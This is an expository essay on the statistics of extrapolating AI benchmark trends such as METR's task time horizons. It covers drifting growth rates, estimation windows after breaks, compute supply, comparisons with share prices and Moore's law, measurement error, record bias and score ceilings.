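A growth rate may also drift a little every year instead of changing once. Suppose each year's rate equals the previous year's plus a random shock *u* with standard deviation *s*:

$$g(t) = g(t-1) + u(t)$$

A shock to the level changes all later results by the same amount. A shock to the growth rate changes next year's result by *u*, the following year's by 2*u*, and so on. Over a forecast of τ years, the first year's shock counts τ times, the second year's τ − 1 times, and the last year's once. These shocks are independent, so their variances add:

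$$\text{extra variance} = s^2\,(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + \tau^2) = s^2\,\frac{\tau(\tau+1)(2\tau+1)}{6}$$

This extra variance grows roughly with the cube of τ, faster than any term in the earlier formula. If *s* is 0.5 doublings a year, it is 0.25 × 14 = 3.5 after three years, which raises the running example's typical error from 2.2 doublings to 2.9. After five years it is 0.25 × 55 = 13.8, which raises the error from 3.2 doublings to 4.9.

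These figures are for a growth rate that starts to wander only after the forecast is made. If the rate also wandered during the five years of data, the average over those years is a worse estimate of the current rate, and the errors are even larger.

| Years ahead | Error with a fixed growth rate | Error if it wanders from now on | Error if it always wandered | Skill against no change in the last case |
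|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 11.2 | 12.5 | 0.84 |

So the third step of the sceptical argument is correct for this kind of series, but only at long enough horizons. The trend forecast's squared error grows with the cube of the horizon, while the part of the no-change forecast's squared error that comes from steady growth grows only with the square, so skill must eventually fall towards zero. In the example, skill peaks at a horizon of three to five years and then falls slowly, reaching one half only at about 90 years according to the formula.

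That slow decline depends on fast growth. If the series grew by 1 doubling a year instead of 3, with the same shocks, the skill five years ahead would be only 0.29. Sceptics would have a much better case against extrapolating a slow-growing benchmark trend.

### How much old data to use

After a break in the growth rate, old data reflect a rate that no longer applies, and recent data are scarce. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, show that it is often better to include some data from before the break. The older data bias the estimate but make it less noisy, and a little bias can be worth accepting.

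Consider a series that grew by 1.7 doublings a year for 4.5 years and then by 3 a year for the last 1.5 years. This is close to what happened to METR's series. A forecaster who averages growth over all six years gets about 2.0 doublings a year, which is 1.0 too low. A forecaster who uses only the last 1.5 years gets the right answer on average, but with four times the variance. Combining bias and variance gives the typical error in the estimate of the current growth rate:

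| Yearly noise *K* (doublings) | Last 1.5 years only | All six years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The short window is better at a noise of 1 and the long window at a noise of 2, with a tie at about 1.4. The choice of window changes the forecast date a good deal, since 9 doublings take three years at 3 a year and nearly four and a half years at 2.0 a year.

The forecaster can also go part of the way back. If *v* is the number of years since the break and *d* is the size of the change in growth, the best share of pre-break data in the window is

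$$\text{share} = \frac{K^2}{2\,d^2\,v}$$

or all the available data if that is less. With *K* = 1, *d* = 1.3 and *v* = 1.5, the share is 20%, so the best window reaches back about four months before the break. With *K* = 2 the formula gives 79%, more than the six years contain. Pesaran and Timmermann prove the same pattern for a broader class of models, in which older data are more useful when the break is small, when it is recent and when the series is noisy. Older data also help more if the series has become noisier since the break, because the early data are then the more precise ones.

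In practice, forecasters don't know when the break happened. Pesaran and Timmermann tried several methods on simulated series of 100 to 200 observations, with 5,000 simulations for each set-up. When a small break came after observation 25 of 100, the standard method for dating breaks gave an average estimate of 16. When a large one came after observation 75, the average estimate was 62. Estimating the date first was still best for large breaks, but for small ones it was better to average the forecasts from windows of many different lengths. When there was no break at all, this averaging raised the squared error by only two or three per cent. The simulations covered forecasts one step ahead, and no AI benchmark series is as long as 100 independent observations.

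If the growth rate shifts randomly every year instead of changing once, old data steadily become less useful, and the best window is about 1.7 × *K*/*s* years long. With *K* = 1 and *s* = 0.5, that is three or four years. A ten-year average would then estimate the current rate worse than a five-year one. For technology costs, Farmer and Lafond's errors kept falling as they used longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, which suggests that yearly shocks to the growth rate were no more than about a tenth as large as the yearly noise. AI's growth rate looks less steady. It rose by about 1.6 doublings a year between 2019 and 2026, which is typical of yearly shocks of about 0.6 over seven years. One change is weak evidence for any value of *s*, but it suggests that 0.5 is not an extreme assumption.

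METR has changed the window it uses to estimate the growth rate. Its 2025 paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, based on only six data points. According to the essay *METR Time Horizons*, the later update added a trend for systems released in 2024 and 2025 and another for 2025 alone. The recent systems gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months. The November 2026 estimate of 3.6 months is nearly the same, so the faster pace has lasted, although the two estimates share some data.

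### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026 Epoch AI tested which kind of curve best predicts AI results outside the data used to fit it. It used four measures: its own index, the logarithm of METR's task time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted eight curves to each measure, including a single straight line, lines with one bend, curves that steepen gradually, and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

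To imitate forecasting, Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, with at least four or five points, and scored its predictions against later results. It then added one more point and repeated the process. It measured the error for the next result and for all results within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month error in advance as the main criterion. It repeated the analysis with four different ways of preparing the data, and checked whether dropping individual results changed which curve predicted best.

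On three of the four measures, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which companies began releasing in 2024, work through a problem at length before answering. Their line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. On the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. That benchmark allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained for. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change in the trend.

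The result is good evidence that AI progress sped up, but weaker evidence about how to forecast it. No forecaster could have fitted a separate trend to reasoning models before any existed, so the winning curve depends on a distinction that became obvious only after the growth rate changed. Several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

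The test also does not show how errors grow with the forecast horizon. Epoch AI based its ranking on the six-month errors and drew no conclusion about how they compare with the errors at three or twelve months. The twelve-month score would understate the growth anyway, because it averages over every result in the year, including those from the first month.

### One break or several

The forecast for the next few years depends on whether the 2024 speed-up was a one-time gain or a lasting change in the growth rate. Around the time of GPT-5, a commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggested that it might be a one-time gain. Companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. Once that stage used as much compute as pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text, its compute could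 not keep growing faster than total training compute. The commenter expected the lasting effect to be less than a year of extra progress.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* supports the first half of this account. Reinforcement learning had been a small part of the cost of training and brought huge returns, so companies used their limited compute to scale it up. The second half has held up less well. A series that grows by 3.3 doublings a year instead of 1.7 is 3.2 doublings ahead of the old trend after two years, which is nearly two years of progress at the old pace.

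The blogger nostalgebraist offers another reading in a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On the Epoch index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's showed no change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Each company sped up only once, so the industry's best score did not double its pace twice. Anthropic's speedup may have come from adopting the same change in training methods a year after OpenAI. Many people instead attribute it to AI speeding up AI research. If nostalgebraist is right, the second speedup is little evidence about whether there will be a third.

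Even with a clear break in the data, it is hard to tell a jump from a change of pace. Another commenter, dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*), redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's progress with a jump at the release of the Mythos model and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards. That fits about as well as METR's account, in which the pace rose 1.9-fold with no jump. Both versions give the same level today, but if the old pace was 1.7 doublings a year, their forecasts diverge by about 0.5 doublings a year, or 1.4 doublings after three years.

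### Chip supply and better algorithms

Forecasters would rather foresee a break than react to one. Castle and colleagues list the conditions for doing so. The break must be predictable, relevant information must exist and be available in time, the forecasting model must use it, the forecaster must have a method for choosing such a model, and the forecasts must be accurate enough to be useful. The Japanese tax rises that made inflation predictable met all these conditions, because the government announced them and their effect on prices was easy to calculate.

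Growth in the supply of AI chips has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI puts the 2023 rate at roughly sixfold. There are signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between two generations of chips.

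These figures describe new chips. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, as Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That can't last if sales keep growing only 2.5-fold a year. If companies buy 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 2.5 in the second, 6.25 in the third and 15.6 in the fourth, the stock grows 3.5-fold, then 2.8-fold, then 2.6-fold, and its yearly growth approaches 2.5-fold. The slowdown may already be visible, since Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, puts the latest year's growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold. Capacity to run AI agents grew faster, by 4.6-fold, because newer chips do that work more efficiently.

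It is harder to estimate how much a slowdown in compute would slow AI progress. If compute growth falls from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold a year, it drops from 1.7 doublings a year to 1.3, or by 23%. Suppose AI capability is growing by 3 doublings a year, of which 1 comes from more compute and 2 from better algorithms, the methods that get more capability out of the same compute. If only the compute part slows, capability growth falls to 2.8 doublings a year, and a forecast for five years ahead comes true about five months late. If both parts slow by 23%, growth falls to 2.3 doublings a year and the delay is about a year and a half.

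Recent evidence from Anthropic points towards the smaller effect. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) attributes most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years to algorithmic progress. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had usually estimated. But Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, also considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a shortage of it would affect algorithmic progress too.

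Algorithmic progress can depend on compute in a second way, because many new methods help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In Davidson's made-up example, a method improves efficiency 1.1-fold at 10²⁰ operations and 4-fold at 10²⁵. Slower growth in compute would then also slow the gains from algorithms. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how AI companies are likely to measure algorithmic progress, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

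Since 2023, chip sales alone have been a poor guide to changes in the rate of AI progress. Growth in sales fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, but progress then sped up, possibly because companies spent 2024 putting the chips sold in 2023 to work. A forecaster who predicted a slowdown from the sales figures would have been wrong about the direction of the change.

### The break in pretraining loss

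The most recent possible break in the trend is an acceleration. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend to these figures. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after a breakpoint in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

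This may be an early sign of faster progress in general, or it may be another one-off. The LessWrong user gw (2026) notes in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI is widely thought to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that arrived around the breakpoint as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this view, the loss fell quickly because OpenAI was catching up, and progress should slow once it has caught up. Nine months at the new pace equal about five years at the old one, so two years of delayed research can explain the whole change only if the normal pace was well above the average for 2022 to 2025. That would be true if pretraining stalled for half of that period.

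It is also unclear how well pretraining loss predicts what AI systems can do. Kaplan says that it helps to predict a model's strength after pretraining but leaves out reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability. At about 5 points for each doubling of the task time horizon, that gap corresponds to more than 4 doublings, none of which a forecaster could have predicted from the loss.

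The 2026 break in loss has not yet produced a matching break in the indices. In Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs, which a measure of text prediction would miss. This is only a hypothesis, and the note proposing it was less thoroughly reviewed than METR's usual research. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. One high score could be the start of a new break or just an ordinary good result.

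A deliberate slowdown would be easier to foresee. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits on measures such as pretraining loss, and exceed each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Like the Japanese tax rises, these limits would be public in advance. Their effect on capability would be much harder to calculate because, as Lorica notes, companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, and could use the wait to find better training methods.

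## Why benchmark trends do not behave like prices

People who distrust extrapolation often have financial markets in mind. Extending a share index's trend over the last five years gives, on average, a worse forecast than assuming the index will stay where it is. A benchmark trend looks much like a share index on a logarithmic chart, and a random walk with drift can describe both, but forecasts of the two behave very differently.

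### Growth compared with noise

The difference lies in the **drift-to-noise ratio** *R*, the average yearly growth *g* over the yearly noise *K*. The no-change forecast misses both the growth and the shocks, so its mean squared error over τ years is *K*²τ + *g*²τ². The trend forecast, with *m* past yearly changes, has the error variance *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*) found earlier. Dividing both by *K*² gives

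$$\text{skill against no change} = 1 - \frac{\tau + \tau^2/m}{\tau + R^2\tau^2} = \frac{(R^2 - 1/m)\,\tau}{1 + R^2\tau}$$

With five past changes, as in the running example, the scores are:

| Series | *R* | 1 year ahead | 3 years ahead | 5 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 3 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Transistors | 2.1 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Solar panels | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
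| Share index | 0.33 | −0.08 | −0.20 | −0.29 |

The ratios for transistors and solar panels come from the cost histories that Farmer and Lafond collected. The ratio for shares comes from Dimson, Marsh and Staunton's *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026*. American shares returned 6.6% a year after inflation from 1900 to 2025, including dividends. In 20 other countries, the standard deviation of yearly returns averaged 23.4%. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 0.3, which the table rounds up to a third. An index of share prices alone would have a lower ratio, because it leaves out dividends.

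The right-hand form of the formula shows that the trend forecast is better whenever *R*² is larger than 1/*m*, whatever the horizon. With five past changes, that means a ratio above 0.45. A longer horizon only widens the gap between the two forecasts, but more data can change which one is better. For a share index with a ratio of a third, the trend forecast is better only with more than nine years of data. Its skill five years ahead rises from −0.29 with five years of data to 0.20 with 20.

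AI series are so short that we can estimate the ratio only roughly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's task time horizons at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR measured 3.6 months in November 2026. These four figures correspond to 1.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.3 doublings a year, with an average of 2.4 and a standard deviation of 0.7, a ratio of 3.4. The true ratio is probably lower, because each figure is a slope through several systems, which smooths out noise. But for the no-change forecast to beat a trend estimated from five yearly changes, the noise would have to exceed 5.4 doublings a year, which would make a typical yearly surprise a factor of about 40.

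Critics can fairly reply that beating the no-change forecast is easy when everyone expects growth. A company deciding how much to invest wants to know whether the trend will continue, so its reference is the trend forecast, which has zero skill relative to itself. Someone who knew the true average growth rate, but not the shocks, would have a skill of τ/(*m* + τ) relative to the trend forecast. In the running example that is 0.17 one year ahead, 0.38 at three years and 0.50 at five, so knowing the growth rate more accurately helps most at long horizons. The sceptical argument's conclusion is still wrong for a series with a ratio near 3 if the reference is the no-change forecast.

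### Why prices are hard to forecast

Shares have a low ratio because trading removes most predictable gains. Suppose a share index had the same yearly noise of about 23% but a ratio of 3. It would return about 70% a year and, if the shocks followed a normal distribution, would fall in only one year in 740. Investors would rush to buy, and the price would jump until future returns looked ordinary again. Economists call a market efficient when trading has moved predictable gains into today's price in this way, apart from the modest return that investors require for bearing risk. The remaining price changes are mostly reactions to news, which nobody can foresee.

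In *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, Saidd (2026) trained nine types of neural network on hourly prices for 12 assets (four cryptocurrencies, four exchange rates and four share indices). The networks forecast prices 4 and 24 hours ahead, over 918 runs. Some had consistently smaller errors than others, but on average they got the direction of the price movement right 50.08% of the time, about the same as chance. This is weak evidence about forecasts several years ahead. If a share index's average yearly growth is a third of its yearly volatility, the ratio over one trading day is only about 0.02, so even its long-run growth would be nearly undetectable over such a short period.

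Trading cannot remove a predictable gain on a benchmark. If everyone expects next year's AI systems to complete tasks ten times as long, that expectation does not raise today's score, because nobody can buy next year's systems today. The expectation does raise the share prices of AI companies. Benchmark scores can therefore be predictable even when the share prices of the companies behind them are not.

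Even market prices can have predictable trends if traders cannot profit from them. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) describes the market for memory chips (DRAM) as close to perfectly competitive, yet in Farmer and Lafond's data the cost of memory fell by about 36% a year over nearly four decades, with a drift-to-noise ratio of 1.2. A trader who expects chips to get cheaper gains nothing by storing them, and cannot buy next year's chips now because they do not exist yet. Benchmark results are similar in that they improve only when someone builds something better.

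### Moore's law as a target

Expectations may even help a technology trend to continue. Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles every year or two, became a target for the chip industry. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of the law at the chip makers Fairchild and Intel, Intel could keep up the pace only if other companies developed the necessary materials and equipment in time. Gordon Moore, who co-founded both companies, and his close associates therefore promoted the law heavily and set up national and later international roadmaps to fix the direction and pace of innovation. Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore agreeing that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

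In Mollick's account, competition discouraged memory chip makers from moving too slowly or too quickly. The first company to sell a new generation of chips could expand production and cut its prices before rivals arrived, so being late was expensive. Companies that were too ambitious could also fall behind. For the 64-kilobit generation, American companies tried to include techniques meant for the next generation and ran into delays, while Japanese companies improved their existing designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. From the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, memory chip density doubled about every 26 months.

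The earlier history of Moore's law is less encouraging. In 1965 Moore drew a line through five data points and predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year for at least ten years. That forecast proved quite accurate, but in 1975 he lowered the rate to a doubling about every two years. Mollick argues that the law seems so reliable partly because people treat a succession of different predictions as one.

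When a growth rate halves, a trend forecast is no better than a no-change forecast, so extending the 1965 line beyond 1975 would have gained nothing. Moore foresaw the change thanks to inside knowledge, which he put at a year or two ahead of most people's, but he got the timing wrong. He expected growth to slow by about 1980, after a new type of memory had used up the remaining gains from clever design. That memory failed commercially, and growth slowed almost immediately.

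A shared target also cannot remove physical and economic limits. The final international semiconductor roadmap predicted that the traditional way of shrinking transistors would become uneconomic in 2021, as HPCwire reported, although its authors insisted that Moore's law would continue for some time.

AI companies have no joint roadmap, so the comparison supports only the weaker claim that rivals may keep one another to a similar pace because none can risk falling behind. That could make an AI trend steadier than any single company's progress, but the pace could still change within a decade.

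### Training for the test

Using a benchmark as a target can also distort its scores. Writing for METR, Thomas Kwa points out that AI companies can train their models on any task that a computer can mark automatically, and that they do so extensively. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, a benchmark's designers would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard.

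METR's latest tests fit this concern. Its researchers asked AI systems to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Computers cannot easily mark either kind of work, and progress on both has been slower than in coding. This does not prove that companies have overfitted to METR's tasks, since judgement may be harder to learn.

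Suppose a benchmark improves by 3.3 doublings a year, but 1 of those doublings comes from practice on similar tasks that does not carry over to other work. A trend forecast could correctly predict 9.9 doublings in three years. Ability on other work, growing by only 2.3 doublings a year, would take 4.3 years to improve as much. Anyone who took the benchmark forecast as a forecast of useful ability would expect that improvement 16 months too early.

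If training for a benchmark adds the same amount to scores every year, the trend stays straight and the problem can't be detected from the benchmark data. If it gave only a single boost, scores are too high by a fixed amount, but their later growth is genuine. Epoch AI's test of four measures is some evidence, though weak, that such training matters, because the one benchmark that companies had not trained for was also the only one without a clear speed-up.

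### Errors that disappear at the next test

A share's closing price contains no measurement error, because it is the price at which people traded. A benchmark result is an estimate from a limited number of tasks, and its random errors, unlike real advances, do not carry over to the next system.

The running example treats all the yearly noise as lasting shocks. Suppose half of the variance of the yearly changes comes from measurement error. The total variance is 1, so the real shocks have a variance of 0.5 a year. Each yearly change is the difference between two measurements, so their two errors contribute the other 0.5. Each error then has a variance of 0.25, or a standard deviation of half a doubling.

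A forecaster who adds average growth to the latest result now makes several kinds of error. Three years ahead, the real shocks still to come contribute 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 to the variance. Past real shocks have distorted the estimated slope, which adds 0.5 × 9/5 = 0.9. Measurement error enters through the first result, the latest result and the future result that the forecast is scored against. The latest result affects both the starting level and the slope, so its weight is 1 + 3/5 = 1.6. Together they add

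$$0.25\,\big(0.6^2 + 1.6^2 + 1^2\big) = 0.98$$

The total is 3.4, and the typical error is its square root, about 1.8 doublings instead of 2.2.

| Years ahead | Typical error if all noise lasts (doublings) | Typical error if half is measurement error (doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.3 |

When some of the scatter in a benchmark series is measurement error, the one-year forecast error is no smaller than if all the scatter came from lasting shocks. This is because measurement errors at the start and end of the year matter as much as a year of real shocks. Measurement errors matter less in longer forecasts because they do not accumulate, while real shocks do. Treating all the scatter as lasting shocks therefore overestimates the error of long-range forecasts.

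A standard error of half a doubling is realistic for METR's data. According to Kwa, the error bars on task time horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which for a 95% interval means a standard error of about that size. The errors are larger for newer systems. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, had an estimated task time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, or a standard error of about 0.9 doublings. Because METR's tests share the same tasks, some of the error is common to all systems, which makes comparisons between two of them a little more precise.

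### Errors that all systems share

Errors shared by all systems don't average out as more systems arrive, but they usually have little effect on a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every task time horizon by 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or about four months of progress at the current pace. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

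An error that grows with task length would be more damaging. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the human times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, and the measured growth rate is wrong as well as the level.

Changing the tasks can have the same effect. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) reports that when METR replaced its set of tasks in January 2026, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. This raised the growth rate from 3.3 to 4.1 doublings a year. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. After three years, forecasts based on the two rates are 2.3 doublings apart, more than the typical total error of 1.8 in the example. Random measurement error matters less at longer horizons, but the forecast error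 caused by a wrong slope keeps growing, and retesting on the same tasks will not reveal it.

Technology costs suggest another reason for caution. Farmer and Lafond's model has a parameter θ that is negative when a good year is more likely to precede a poor one. Measurement error has this effect and corresponds to a θ of about −0.27. But after excluding eight technologies with unreliable estimates, Farmer and Lafond found a positive θ in 35 of the remaining 45. The value that matched their forecast errors was 0.63, which makes long-range errors larger.

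The technologies closest to AI lie between the two cases. Farmer and Lafond's estimates of θ are 0.19 for transistors, 0.14 for memory chips and −0.15 for hard drives, though each is very uncertain. One series can also show both tendencies. For example, real progress in AI may come in runs while noisy tests hide part of the pattern. Measurement error is therefore a good reason to distrust year-to-year movements in a benchmark, but a weaker reason to expect small forecast errors at long range.

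### Records and releases

AI trend lines usually follow the best result so far, which can never fall. A share index also has a record high, but investors cannot sell at that level once the index has dropped. Users of AI can keep using last year's best system for as long as its developer offers it. The best result so far is therefore a reasonable measure of what AI can do, whereas a share index's record high is a poor guide to a portfolio's current value.

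Because the record leaves out every bad result, it may make AI progress look steadier than it is. The size of this effect depends on the drift-to-noise ratio. On average, a random walk with yearly drift *g* and yearly noise *K* lies about *K*²/(2*g*) below its highest point so far. For a share index with a ratio of a third, this is a large gap, one and a half times the yearly noise. In the running example it is only 0.17 doublings.

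Keeping only the best result creates a bias towards lucky scores. If a benchmark tests five equally capable systems, each with a standard error of half a doubling, the best score will be about 0.6 doublings too high on average. A constant bias raises the level of the trend but does not change its slope. The bias grows, however, if companies release more systems or the tests become noisier. With a standard error of 0.9 doublings, the best score from the same five systems would be about 1 doubling too high on average, and the increase in bias from 0.6 to 1 would look like progress.

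A lucky record also stays in place until another system beats it, so measurement errors last longer in the record than in individual results. This hardly matters when progress is fast. At 3 doublings a year, the typical system catches up with a lead of 0.6 doublings in about two and a half months, but at half a doubling a year it takes more than a year.

A benchmark record stays flat between model releases and then jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a large jump in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 held the record with a task time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. That is a gain of 1.3 doublings, compared with the 0.7 expected over that period at a pace of 3.3 doublings a year. The post warns against taking the exact figure literally.

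Jumps make a forecast depend on its date. With five years of data, a three-year forecast that adds average growth to the latest result would be about 2 doublings higher just after the Opus 4.6 release than just before it. A straight line fitted to many systems would move much less, so it is the safer method just after a jump.

The jumps also add noise. Suppose that new records arrive at random times, on average λ a year, and that each adds the same amount, *g*/λ. The variance of yearly growth is then λ × (*g*/λ)² = *g*²/λ, so the timing of releases alone limits the drift-to-noise ratio to √λ. The ratio is at most 2 with four records a year and 3 with nine. Companies probably release systems at more regular intervals, which would reduce the noise, but jumps of unequal size would increase it. This is another reason to think the rough estimate of 3.4 is too high. Even one record a year, however,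 would leave the ratio at 1, well above the 0.45 at which the no-change forecast becomes as good as extrapolation.

Choosing which results to plot can hide noise in a trend. Moore's 1975 chart of chip complexity has no points between 1965 and 1968. Mollick explains that Moore wanted to show the most complex chips manufacturers could make economically, and left out those years because no product came close to that limit. In 1977 Moore's Intel co-founder, Robert Noyce, reused the chart in two widely read articles without explaining the selection. Readers saw almost 20 years of unbroken growth, although the missing chips would have fallen below the line. Leaving out points in the middle barely changes the slope, but it makes the trend look more dependable than it was.

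AI records have a similar gap because they depend on what companies choose to release. Kinniment and colleagues evaluated public models. If a company keeps its strongest system for internal use, the public record flattens while the technology continues to improve, then jumps if the company later releases that system. A forecaster could mistake the flat period for a slowdown in research and the jump for an acceleration.

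## Ceilings, replaced tests and what a score measures

A benchmark trend also depends on the test that produces it. Percentage scores stop at 100, and researchers have to replace a test once the best systems reach the top, whereas a share price has no upper limit and keeps the same unit for decades. A benchmark score is also useful only if it reflects what AI systems can do outside the test. Any of these problems can make an extrapolation wrong even if AI progress is steady.

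### Scores that approach 100%

Tier 4 is the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. When Epoch AI released it in July 2025, the best AI system solved about 5% of the problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning its scores can no longer separate the best systems.

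A straight line through the two scores rises by 6.6 points a month. It passes 100% eleven days after the second score and reaches 177% a year after that score. The no-change forecast can be wrong by at most 2.4 points, so on the percentage scale it is certain to beat the line. This is not evidence that AI systems will stop improving at mathematics, because the test has almost no room left to show improvement.

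Forecasters avoid impossible values by converting a score *p* to its **logit**:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction is the odds, or the number of right answers for each wrong one. A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 5% has −2.9 and 97.6% has 3.7. Logits have no upper or lower limit. They also undo the S-curve σ, so Epoch AI's formula for a benchmark score becomes

$$\text{logit}(\text{score}) = \alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)$$

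If capability *C* rises steadily, the logit of the score rises in a straight line, but the percentage score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A gain of one logit takes a score from 5% to 12.5%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%.

On this scale, the best Tier 4 score rose by 6.6 logits in 14 months, and the odds of a right answer doubled about every six weeks. Another year at that pace would bring the score to 99.99%. That is below 100%, but it is worthless as a forecast. If one question in 50 has a wrong answer key, a system that answers every question correctly will score only 98%, and Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks have high error rates.

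On a small test, one more right answer near the ceiling can change the logit score a lot. On a 50-question test, going from 25 right answers to 26 adds 0.08 logits, while going from 48 to 49 adds 0.71, and a perfect score has an infinite logit. Guessing can also create a floor. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a system that knows a fifth of the answers and guesses the rest scores 40% on average.

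A test is most informative when scores are in the middle of its scale. The range from 10% to 90% spans 4.4 logits, and Tier 4 scores would have crossed it in about nine months at their average pace. Forecasters can't get a trend several years long from a single test whose scores rise that fast.

### Finding a ceiling in early data

For a percentage score, everyone knows where the ceiling is. For other measures, such as the task time horizon, a forecaster who suspects a ceiling has to estimate it from the data. Let *L* be the ceiling and *y* the current level on an S-curve:

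$$y = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Far below the ceiling, this is almost the same as the exponential *L*·e^(k(t−t₀)). Dividing the exponential by the S-curve gives

$$\frac{\text{exponential}}{\text{S-curve}} = 1+e^{k(t-t_0)} = \frac{1}{1-y/L}$$

| Level as a share of the ceiling | Exponential divided by S-curve | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 0.07 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 1.33 | 0.4 |
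| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 10 | 3.3 |

METR's error bars have usually covered a factor of two in each direction. When a series is at a tenth of its ceiling, the two curves differ by 11%, which is too little to see in such data. Even at half the ceiling, the gap is only as large as the error bar on a single system. Several systems together would reveal the bend sooner, but the forecaster also has to estimate the growth rate *k*, and a slightly lower value can hide much of the gap.

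Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026. If the true figure is 30 hours, the early doubling time is 3.6 months and growth will level off at 300 hours, the S-curve reaches one-month tasks in about 13 months, compared with 9 months for an exponential. The exponential reaches one-year tasks (2,000 working hours) after 22 months, and the S-curve never does. Today's data could hardly reveal a ceiling at ten times the present level.

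In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss scored four curves on how well each predicts data left out of the fit. The scores differed by at most about six points, even though one of the curves levels off. The S-curve that Ge, Bastani and Bastani published depends on the same kind of data.

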